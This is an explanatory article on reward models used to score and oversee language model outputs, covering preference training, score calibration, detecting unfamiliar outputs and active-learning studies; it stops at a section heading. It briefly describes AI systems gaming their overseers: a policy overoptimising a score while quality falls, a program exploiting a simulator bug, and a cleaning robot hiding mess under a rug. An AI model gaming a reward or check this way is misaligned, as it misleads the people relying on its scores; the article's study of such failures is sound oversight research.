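# Reward models as overseers of language model outputs, and how well they detect unfamiliar ones

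## What a reward model is and why it is used for oversight

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would judge a language model's output. It takes a prompt (what the user asked) and a response (what the language model wrote) and returns one number, the score. A higher score means people would probably judge the response to be better. Developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train the network to reproduce them. The network can then score new responses without further human help, for a tiny fraction of what a human evaluator would cost. The language model whose responses it scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

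Reward models for text are usually language models adapted to judge it. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how reward models perform under realistic disturbances, distinguishes three families. A discriminative reward model has an extra layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score. A generative reward model writes a verdict in words, and the probability it assigns to those words is the score. The third family comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on human preferences. Developers can then compute an implicit score from the trained policy.

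### The cost of careful evaluation

A learned judge is useful because people don't have time to evaluate every output carefully. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Its designers want to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker substitutes, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which only roughly track what the user cares about. The paper calls this the problem of scalable oversight, where designers have a good way of evaluating behaviour but it takes too long to use often.

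The same problem occurs at a larger scale with text. *IPR* (2025), which presents a system for choosing which language model should answer each prompt, needed quality ratings for more than 1.5 million examples. It describes human ratings as the gold standard but uses a reward model instead. If each response took two minutes to rate, 1.5 million ratings would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person, and technical responses would probably take longer.

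"Scalable oversight" has since acquired a second meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. This definition concerns the difficulty of oversight, whereas Amodei and colleagues had worried about its expense. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem* (2024), argued that expense is still the more central problem, because people could work out whether any one action was good if they investigated it for long enough, but they can't do that for every action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two definitions and reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. That claim seems too strong,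 since learned reward models address much the same problem.

Reward models are useful when people can judge responses but paying them to judge every one would be too expensive. If people could not tell a good response from a bad one even with unlimited time, a reward model trained on their judgements would mostly reproduce their errors.

### How far a few judgements stretch

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes an early test of reward models on Atari games and simulated control tasks. Training a separate reward model reduced the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

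Recent figures for harder tasks are more modest. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert, giving each piece a detailed critique and a score. Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 evaluations, and counted the resulting improvement as 100%. Then they trained each model against an evaluator built from a model of its own size, and measured how much of the improvement they recovered and how many expert evaluations they used.

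With no expert feedback to learn from, the cheap evaluator recovered 8% of the improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans. Fine-tuning it on the expert's written critiques did far better:

- for the stories, all of the improvement with 3 times fewer expert evaluations, or about 80% with up to 20 times fewer;
- for the plans, all of it with 10 times fewer.

Putting the expert's guidance into the evaluator's prompt needed even fewer evaluations (30 to 50 times fewer) but recovered only about 35%. For the plans, this was no better than leaving the evaluator unchanged.

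Most of the expert evaluations in the prompting runs were used to choose between candidate evaluators and to check whether the policy had begun to overoptimise, that is, to push the score up while true quality fell. This matters for any overseer, because finding out when the score had stopped being trustworthy took more expert effort than producing it. The multipliers should be treated with some caution, because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and human experts may be less consistent than the model that replaced them.

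*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses far fewer labels, about a hundred, to correct the biases of a language model that already acts as a judge and to bring its stated probabilities into line with how often it is right. On three of four benchmarks, the corrected judge gave better probabilities than the same model's raw output. A hundred labels can be enough for this because the judge gained most of its competence in earlier training. The figure doesn't indicate how many labels it would take to build a judge of unfamiliar material from scratch.

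### Three uses for the score

The best-known use of a reward model is as a training signal. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can skip the reward model where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example of training on such rule-based rewards. Many projects use both methods. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes a model for images and text whose developers checked answers of a few words by rule, with 98% accuracy, and added a reward model for qualities that no rule captures. When the policy reasoned at length before answering, they used the reward model to score only the final answer, because the long reasoning was unlike anything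 it had learned to judge. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the reward model does not assess the reasoning.

A reward model can also choose among a policy's samples without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The remaining use is monitoring after deployment. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) noted in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that reward models can estimate how closely a deployed language model's responses follow the behaviour its developers wanted. Automatic evaluation metrics have long been used for this purpose, and Gehrmann (2025) found in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward model researchers and metrics researchers work mostly separately and repeat each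 other's mistakes.

A scoring error does more harm in some of these uses than in others. In monitoring, it lets a bad response through. Best-of-n selects for responses that the reward model overrates, and training teaches the policy to write more of them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore advises developers to watch for responses with unusually high scores but weak independent support, and to test a trained policy with something other than the reward model used to train it. Monitoring a policy with that same reward model gives little independent evidence, because the policy has already learned to write responses that the model scores highly.

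### The 2016 proposals

Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, worked out the basic plan in informal essays, some of which appeared on the explanatory website Arbital. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* uses the example of a system that answers questions. The usual way to train such a system was to have people write answers for it to imitate. Christiano objected that this treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless, even a clumsy but clear answer or an honest admission of ignorance. He preferred to have people rate the system's own answers.

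Unlike written answers, ratings go out of date as the system learns, because they describe answers it no longer gives. People therefore have to keep supplying new ones. Christiano suggested training an evaluator alongside the system to predict the ratings, with active and semi-supervised learning to cut the number of labels needed further. He left open whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare answers. Comparisons would stay usable as the system improved, whereas someone would have to keep readjusting absolute scores.

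For example, suppose a company wants a reward model for English summaries of forum posts. It has 50,000 summaries and can pay people to judge 1,000 of them.

- **Supervised learning** uses only the 1,000 judged summaries. The network learns to predict each judgement from the post and its summary.
- **Semi-supervised learning** also uses the 49,000 that nobody has judged, for instance to learn what summaries of forum posts generally look like.
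- **Active learning** concerns which 1,000 people judge. Instead of a random draw, the learner requests judgements on the summaries it expects to learn most from.

The company can combine active and semi-supervised learning, since one decides where the labels go and the other makes use of everything left unlabelled.

Amodei and colleagues took up the plan in their section on scalable oversight, which they acknowledged drew heavily on an informal essay by Christiano. They posed the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but has to do well in all of them. They proposed a first experiment that would reveal the reward in a random 10% of episodes and test whether the agent learned nearly as fast as it would with the reward shown in every episode. The agent would also have to outperform a baseline that discarded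 the unlabelled episodes.

The first proposed approach was "supervised reward learning", which trains a model to predict the reward and uses it to estimate the payoff of unlabelled episodes, giving those estimates less weight than known rewards. The second, "semi-supervised or active reward learning", adds methods that reduce the number of labels needed. For example, the agent might learn to spot significant events and ask for their rewards.

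They also wanted the agent to learn when an easily obtained signal can stand in for the real reward. The cleaning robot might find that asking the user "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection very well. If the robot hid the mess under the rug, the answer would stop being a good predictor, because the user would say yes but an inspection would find the dirt. Christiano called noticing such a change "detecting context changes" and made it a test of success. A good learner should notice that its estimate of the reward no longer applies, and ask for feedback.

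Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) developed the approach into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that a separate reward model lets developers ask separately whether the reward model captures what people want and whether the policy does what the reward model rewards. They had no principled solution for unfamiliar inputs. As fallbacks, they suggested widening the training data until it covered all the relevant cases, or detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing them to a human.

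### Familiar or unfamiliar, good or bad

An output is in-distribution if it resembles the reward model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For the company's reward model, another English summary of a forum post is in-distribution and a German one is OOD. LeVine and colleagues tested a similar contrast by translating prompts and responses into French, Spanish and German and giving them to a reward model trained on English summaries. The model's accuracy fell, more for translated responses than for translated prompts.

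Whether a text is OOD depends on the training set. The German summary would be in-distribution for a reward model trained on German. Texts can also be more or less OOD, and researchers distinguish near-OOD from far-OOD. An English summary with a few words replaced at random is near-OOD, and one with nearly every word replaced at random is far-OOD.

None of this settles whether a response is any good. Take a forum post in which a woman asks whether her flatmate, who moved out in March, still owes rent for April. Four summaries of it might look like this:

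| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An English summary that gives the dates and the question correctly | An English summary that claims the flatmate has already paid |
| **Unfamiliar** | A correct German summary, for a user who asked for German | A German summary that claims the flatmate has already paid |

A low score is meant to mark a bad output, so the two summaries with the false claim about the rent should score low. An OOD alarm is meant to mark unfamiliar outputs, so it should flag both German summaries, including the correct one. It doesn't need to flag the false English summary, because the low score should already mark that one as bad.

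A single score for both quality and unfamiliarity usually treats anything strange as bad, which can penalize good outputs. Leike and colleagues used the example of a 2016 match in which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move (move 37) that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A program that wins by exploiting a bug in its simulator also does something no human would have recommended. An overseer that marks down everything unfamiliar would penalize both the brilliant move and the exploit, while one that relies on its scores even for unfamiliar outputs may reward the exploit.

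The false German summary is the most worrying case, because if the reward model happens to give it a high score, only the alarm can stop it. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that meets data unlike its training data to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A reward model with no alarm can at best meet the first requirement. When the alarm goes off, the score carries little information, whether high or low, and somebody has to read the summary. This takes up human time that the reward model was meant to save, even when the German summary is correct.

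## Collecting judgements and training the first model

The company with 50,000 forum summaries must decide what to ask people before it spends its budget of 1,000 judgements. They could say which of two summaries is better, grade each summary, or say whether it meets a written rule. If the policy reasons step by step before answering, they could also mark each step. The choice affects the price and determines whether a score can later show that a summary is bad, or only that it is worse than another.

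### What to ask people

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason: someone who can't decide whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be sure which of two responses is more accurate. What the reward model learns depends heavily on the rejected responses. If they are all obviously bad, it may learn to recognise poor formatting but not subtle falsehoods. If they are nearly as good as the preferred ones, the labels become noisy and expensive.

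Many comparisons end in a tie. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions using a written order of priorities. When the supplied documents contained the answer, the developers looked first at whether the response attempted one, then at whether it was faithful to the documents, correct and complete. When the documents didn't contain the answer, a response that declined to give one won. Only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons produced a winner. The developers discarded the rest, so their training data contained no examples of two equally good answers.

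Some preference pairs cost almost nothing to collect. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a judge of short stories on 21,000 pairs from the discussion site Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. But a pair doesn't record why one response won, and the reason can differ between forums. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that the most popular comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct.

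Absolute grades apply to one response at a time, so an overseer can compare them with a pass mark or track their average from month to month. But people use the scale differently, and one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues therefore chose yes-or-no labels, each attached to a written principle such as "code readability". They started from 40,821 examples in which people had written paragraphs of feedback, and used a language model to extract the principles and verdicts. They dropped principles that a response met only partially, and kept the others only where every annotator had made a similar point. This left about 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles. When three volunteers checked a sample of 126, their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label in 88.9% of cases.

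Written feedback is slow to produce, and this method discards most of what the feedback yields. But the overseer can find out which rule a response broke and add a new rule without retraining the reward model.

Pass/fail labels are much cheaper when an expert has already written down the right answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, asked two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whether answers to exam questions matched the experts' answers. Cohen's kappa between the two models, a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 when two judges always agree, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 across college subjects. The models could still share mistakes that a person would catch.

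Step-by-step labels let an overseer see where the reasoning in a response went wrong. A reward model trained on them is called a process reward model, while one that scores only the complete response is called an outcome reward model. Labellers have to agree on what counts as a step, and on whether a good step is one that is correct or one that is likely to lead to the right answer, since a correct step may not help reach the answer.

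Developers often generate these labels automatically, but this also takes a lot of computation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports that generating the data for HRM, a process reward model, took about 2,457 hours of processor time, while training took only about 120. The survey also reports a test in which the two kinds of reward model chose among candidate solutions to school mathematics problems. The final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model. The rate of errors in the steps fell further, from 4.4% to 3.5%.

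### The network and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. That model's last layer turns its internal representation of the text into a probability for each possible next word. Developers replace this layer with one that turns the same representation into a single number, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RRC*. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from ordinary text.

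To train this network on preference pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, and *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) notes that Zermelo had studied a similar model in 1929. It gives every competitor a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how likely one is to beat the other. In a reward model, the competitors are responses and the strengths are their scores:

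P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one pair is −ln σ(score of winner − score of loser), and training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss.

Suppose the network gives 2.1 to the summary with the correct dates and 0.9 to the one that claims the flatmate has already paid. The gap is 1.2, so the network predicts a 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%, probability that people will prefer the correct summary. If the labeller preferred the correct summary, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If the labeller preferred the false one, the loss is about 1.46, and training narrows the gap between the scores. Once the gap in favour of the labeller's choice reaches 4, the predicted preference is 98%, and widening the gap further reduces the loss very little.

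Now add the same constant to both scores:

| Added to both scores | Correct summary | False summary | Gap | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| +10 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| −10 | −7.9 | −9.1 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |

The constant cancels, because (2.1 + c) − (0.9 + c) is 1.2 whatever c is. A league table of sports teams has one such constant, which statisticians fix by requiring the teams' strengths to add up to zero. A reward model has a separate free constant for every prompt, because each pair compares two responses to the same prompt. The constants in a real network aren't random, since the same weights process every prompt, but the loss doesn't constrain them.

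This is a serious problem for an alarm. If the company flags every summary that scores below 0, it will flag neither summary with the scores in the top row but both, including the correct one, with the scores in the bottom row, even though the two networks rank the summaries identically and have the same loss. Only the gap between scores has a meaning (1.2 corresponds to odds of about 3.3 to 1). The free constant also complicates using raw scores to detect unfamiliar outputs.

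A response can win a comparison without being acceptable. If both summaries wrongly claim that the flatmate has paid, training still raises the score of the better-written one. Best-of-n sampling may therefore pick the least bad of several inadequate responses. Rho and Lee (2025) studied this problem in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, and in their experiments the number of such failures more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32.

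### Giving the score a fixed zero

The most direct remedy is to collect some absolute labels. A network trained on grades usually minimises the squared difference between its score and the grade, so adding a constant to an accurate score increases the loss. A network trained on pass/fail labels learns the probability of a pass, which is meaningful for a single response.

A developer who already has a pairwise reward model could add a calibration layer that turns its raw scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends this for uses such as safety gating (blocking an output unless the estimated chance that it is acceptable is high enough). If the layer's only input is the raw score, it can correct an offset that all prompts share but not offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, because a score of 2.1 may belong to a good response to one prompt and a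 bad response to another.

A separate pass/fail head avoids this problem. It is a second output layer on the same network that uses the network's representation of the prompt and response instead of the finished score. The company could train the ranking head on its pairs and the pass/fail head on a smaller number of absolute labels.

Another remedy is to score a reference response to the same prompt and subtract its score from the new response's. If an acceptable reference scores 0.9 and the new response 2.1, the difference is 1.2 whatever the free constant is. This needs no new labels, but it does need an acceptable reference for every prompt, which is hard to supply when users are writing the prompts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe using the policy's own most likely response as the reference, a common shortcut in training. That works when the aim is to improve on what the policy already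 does. It would be a poor way to detect bad responses, because if the policy's usual response is bad, another equally bad one looks normal.

Rho and Lee change the question instead. They show people several responses and let them reject them all. Rejection is an extra option with a fixed score of 0, and the probability of choosing response i becomes

P(i) = e^(score of i) / (1 + the sum of e^(score) over all the responses)

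If two responses score 1.0 and −0.5, the model predicts that people choose the first 63% of the time, the second 14%, and neither 23%. Adding 10 to both scores would reduce the predicted chance of rejecting both almost to zero, which would raise the loss wherever people had rejected both. Adding the same constant to every score therefore no longer leaves the loss unchanged, and a score above 0 means that people are more likely to accept the response than reject it.

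The standard can vary with the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a poem that they would reject in a factual answer. Rho and Lee used this score to decide whether to show a response at all, which reduced false acceptances by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-n. They warn developers not to rebalance the data if rejections are rare, because that would shift the zero point. Doubling rejections relative to the other choices, for example, would lower every score by about 0.69.

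All these remedies define what is acceptable for outputs like those that people labelled, so the false German summary could still pass.

### A number or a written judgement

The network described above is a discriminative, or scalar, reward model. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original last layer and often produces written reasoning before its verdict.

Generative reward models, which write out a judgement, generally pick the better response more often than scalar ones, which only output a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* collects comparisons in which both kinds started from the same language model. In one, reward models trained on school mathematics chose among 32 answers to harder competition problems. The scalar model chose correctly 39.0% of the time and the generative model 44.6%. In another, on unfamiliar physics questions,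 the generative model scored 73% and the scalar model 64%. The policies in these tests are old. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that generative models generalise better to unfamiliar data, but relies on a single earlier paper for the claim. A reward model can be right more often about unfamiliar material and still give no warning that the material is unfamiliar. The survey notes that a generative model can leave an important requirement out of its criteria and still write a fluent judgement.

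The advantage of generative reward models shrinks when developers use their verdicts as a training signal. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same small Llama model on the same preferences. The generative one was significantly better at ranking responses, but most of its lead disappeared in reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the usual practice of using the verdict's probability as the score. After the model reasons, this probability often collapses, so it no longer distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one. Scoring each response by how many others it beats worked better, and raised the trained policy's result on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

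Raychev and colleagues found a similar split between judges that reason before giving a verdict and judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But policies trained against the verdict-only judges reached higher ratings in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, which works like a chess rating. The one trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end.

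This evidence against written reasoning has limits. Both kinds of judge are generative, they were trained by different methods, and the stories were rated by another language model instead of people. That model also gave its verdicts without reasoning, so its preferences may have partly matched those of the verdict-only judges. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The results do show that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy.

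Monitoring puts no such pressure on the policy, so the ranking results are more relevant there, although a monitor often has only one response to judge and much of the evidence comes from comparing several. Computing time may determine which model to use. In one comparison that the survey reports, a scalar model took 18.7 seconds per thousand examples and a generative one took 92.5. For the company's 50,000 summaries, that is 16 minutes against 77, a difference it could easily accept. Models that reason at length can take more than 10 seconds per item, and even at 10 seconds each, the summaries would take almost six days if processed one at a time. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that checking each response several times multiplies the computation again.

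The survey suggests running a low-compute scalar model on everything and sending only the uncertain or high-stakes cases to a generative one. This is sensible, but it assumes that the scalar model is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong.

### Rounding scores to discrete levels

Even within one prompt, a difference in score may not reflect a difference in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally correct answers. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

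Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. They propose measuring how often a better response gets a higher score (discriminative ability) separately from how often equally good responses get scores within a small tolerance of each other (specificity). Most benchmarks are built on the assumption that one response is always better, so they measure only discriminative ability. A reward model can do perfectly on them and still give equally good responses widely different scores, and a policy in training can learn to exploit those differences.

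Their remedy groups responses with similar scores. For several responses to one prompt, the algorithm runs the reward model four times on each, switching off a random 2% of the network's units each time. The variation in the scores gives a rough measure of their uncertainty. The algorithm then estimates the probability that two scores lie within a chosen distance of each other, and puts responses in the same group if that probability is high enough for every pair in it. Finally, it replaces the scores with whole numbers that rank the groups.

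For Skywork V1, the chosen distance was 10 points and the required probability was 80%. This procedure can treat two responses as equally good when their scores differ by 5 points, but the Bradley-Terry formula would turn that gap into a 99.3% preference. The formula can therefore greatly overstate a reward model's confidence.

Rounding has a price. On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, four reward models changed as follows (all figures are percentages, and accuracy here means that every correct answer scored above every wrong one):

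| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 41.4 → 78.5 | 97.0 → 82.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 → 56.0 | 93.3 → 85.4 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Accuracy falls steeply because a single correct answer grouped with a wrong one counts as a failure for the whole prompt. However, policies trained on the rounded scores did clearly better in 10 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none, though all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

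An overseer can usefully treat small gaps as ties. The levels can't serve as an alarm, because they only rank responses to the same prompt. Even if every response to a prompt is bad, some will be in the top level, and a single response has nothing to be grouped with.

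## Choosing which outputs people should judge

If the company chooses summaries at random, many of its 1,000 judgements will go to summaries that the reward model already judges correctly. Active learning uses a partly trained reward model to choose what people judge next. This can reduce the number of judgements needed only if the model's uncertainty shows where it is wrong, and an overseer needs the same information after deployment. Reported reductions for reward models range from none to rather more than half.

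### The loop

Suppose the company collects preferences between pairs of summaries of the same post. A typical procedure would be:

1. People judge 200 pairs drawn at random, and the developers train a first reward model on them.
2. The developers draw a few thousand unjudged pairs and run the reward model on each.
3. An acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a label would be, gives every pair a number.
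4. People judge the 100 pairs with the highest numbers.
5. The developers add these labels to the earlier ones and retrain the reward model.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, which takes eight rounds.

Larger batches mean fewer delays while people work, but more of the choices then rest on an outdated model.

The loop can also train a policy directly. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used it with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. In each round, the current policy wrote two new responses to each prompt in a random set, so the new labels described its latest behaviour. They then retrained from the original weights on all the labels collected so far, assuming that labels cost more than computing time. With policies of about a billion parameters, choosing which pairs to label raised the win rate (how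 often a judge prefers the trained policy's response) by 1–6% on average.

### Acquisition rules

The simplest rule, least confidence, picks the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. It needs only one reward model, but a prediction can be near 50% for two reasons. People may be divided, for instance between a short summary and a more detailed one. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more labels won't resolve it. Or the reward model may have been trained on too few similar pairs. This is epistemic uncertainty, the kind worth collecting more labels to reduce.

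An ensemble can help separate toss-ups from choices that the existing labels don't settle. Developers train several reward models with different random starting points or different portions of the data, and compare their predictions. If all of them predict 50%, this suggests the choice is a toss-up. If some predict 10% and others 90%, the existing labels don't settle it. Under the ensemble variance rule, people judge the pair on which the predictions vary most.

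Expected information gain measures the same disagreement in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For a prediction p, the uncertainty about the label is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the expected gain from a label is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Consider two pairs of summaries and an ensemble of four reward models:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
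|---|---|---|
| Four predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the four H values | 1 bit | 0.60 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Variance | 0 | 0.125 |

Least confidence ranks these pairs equally because both averages are 0.5. The other two rules choose pair B. Its label yields less than one bit of information because even the most confident members aren't certain which label it will get. H(0.1) is 0.47 bits and H(0.2) is 0.72. The calculation treats the four members as the only possibilities, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the ensemble.

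Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, asks which measurements would best pin down a model's parameters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply it to preference pairs. They describe each pair by a list of numbers z, the difference between the two responses in the network's internal representation, and assume that the gap between the scores is z·θ, where θ is the list of weights to learn. Each label adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to an information matrix H (a different H from the one above). Two classical criteria use this matrix:

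- **D-optimal design** picks the pair that most increases the determinant of H, which shrinks the whole region of plausible weights.
- **G-optimal design** tries to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about any pair's score gap. A greedy version picks the pair for which √(zᵀH⁻¹z) is largest.

Zhao and Jun object that both criteria use the width of a confidence interval but not its location. Suppose the estimated gap is 3.0 ± 2.0 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. G-optimal design would choose the first pair because its interval is wider, but that interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0, entirely above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second pair's interval runs from −0.6 to 1.0, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun therefore subtract the size of the estimated gap from the uncertainty and pick the pair with the largest result. This gives −1.0 for the first pair and 0.6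 for the second, so they would choose the second.

They prove that this can make a large difference in a simple case where each of d pairs depends on its own weight and every true gap is 1 except one small gap, ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs about d/ε² labels, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels, respectively.

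The rule is designed to find the winner of each pair, which suits best-of-n better than an overseer that needs calibrated probabilities. Labeling stops once the interval for the reward gap runs from 1.0 to 5.0, even though those gaps correspond to preferences of 73% and 99%.

Diversity rules select outputs to cover the pool, without using the model's predictions. A common version picks the output that is farthest, in the network's internal representation, from anything people have already judged. This is particularly useful for choosing a batch, since the 100 most uncertain pairs may all concern disputes about rent, and judging ten of them might teach the model nearly as much as judging all 100. However, the farthest outputs may be gibberish, which people don't need a reward model to recognise.

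### Two tests in which random choice did as well

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested several of these rules on a task much like the company's. They wanted to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make, because at five minutes each, the 100,000 used to train a good summarisation model would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

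Gleave and Irving compared four rules for choosing which human judgements to train a reward model on: random choice, least confidence, ensemble variance and Thompson sampling, which picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the comparison that this member scores highest. Their pool was 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which people had already judged. The learner could reveal 4,096 of those judgements. For each one, it drew 16 comparisons at random and used the rule to pick one of them. The reward model had 417 million parameters, and they repeated each experiment five times. No other rule significantly outperformed random choice on Reddit posts or on news articles, which the model had not seen in training. The result was the same with 1,024 judgements.

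A selection rule can fail because its uncertainty estimates are bad or because all the examples are about equally informative. To find out which, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human judgements and used it as an artificial labeller. They knew the exact probability behind every label, so they could measure each ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members, which explains about 13% of the variation in error.

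The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so when it predicted a 70% preference, it was right about 70% of the time. An overseer could have trusted its predicted probabilities on average and still had little idea which judgements were wrong because the ensemble lacked data.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar. All started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the weights given to training examples. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but it may also leave little disagreement among the members' predictions.

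Their experiment covered one task with small models, and the task left little room for improvement. Even when trained on the whole dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels on Reddit summaries only 62% of the time. The experiment also drew on a pool of existing pairs, which may have offered fewer informative comparisons than new pairs would.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested whether choosing which pairs of responses to judge helps with newer models. They trained four policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which a judge compares the policy's latest responses during training. Their selection rule, essentially the one Muldrew and colleagues proposed, takes the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit score. The judges were three reward models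 of varying quality and several versions of GPT-5.

Active selection did not consistently improve win rates over random choice. The harmlessness tests covered three of the policies and four judges, with three runs each. Active selection had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve comparisons, and random choice did in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice did better for all three policies, including by 85% to 66% for Qwen3-1.7B. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds for one round of selecting and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

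It did seem to prevent some collapses. Oh and colleagues also measured the policies on seven standard benchmarks, and with weaker judges accuracy sometimes fell sharply:

| Policy and judge | Change in accuracy, random choice | Change in accuracy, active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
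| Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa | −5.3 | −2.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, active selection does not significantly reduce these collapses, which seems inconsistent with the figures for Gemma-2B. But the averages for Gemma and Llama come from three runs with very different results, so a few collapsed runs may account for most of the difference between active and random selection. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, no policy collapsed, and random selection left accuracy slightly higher for all three policies. In these experiments, a stronger reward model seems to protect against collapse more reliably than active selection does.

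Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. They suggest that a modern policy's responses are already informative enough that it can learn most of what it needs from a random sample of them.

### Tests in which selection saved labels

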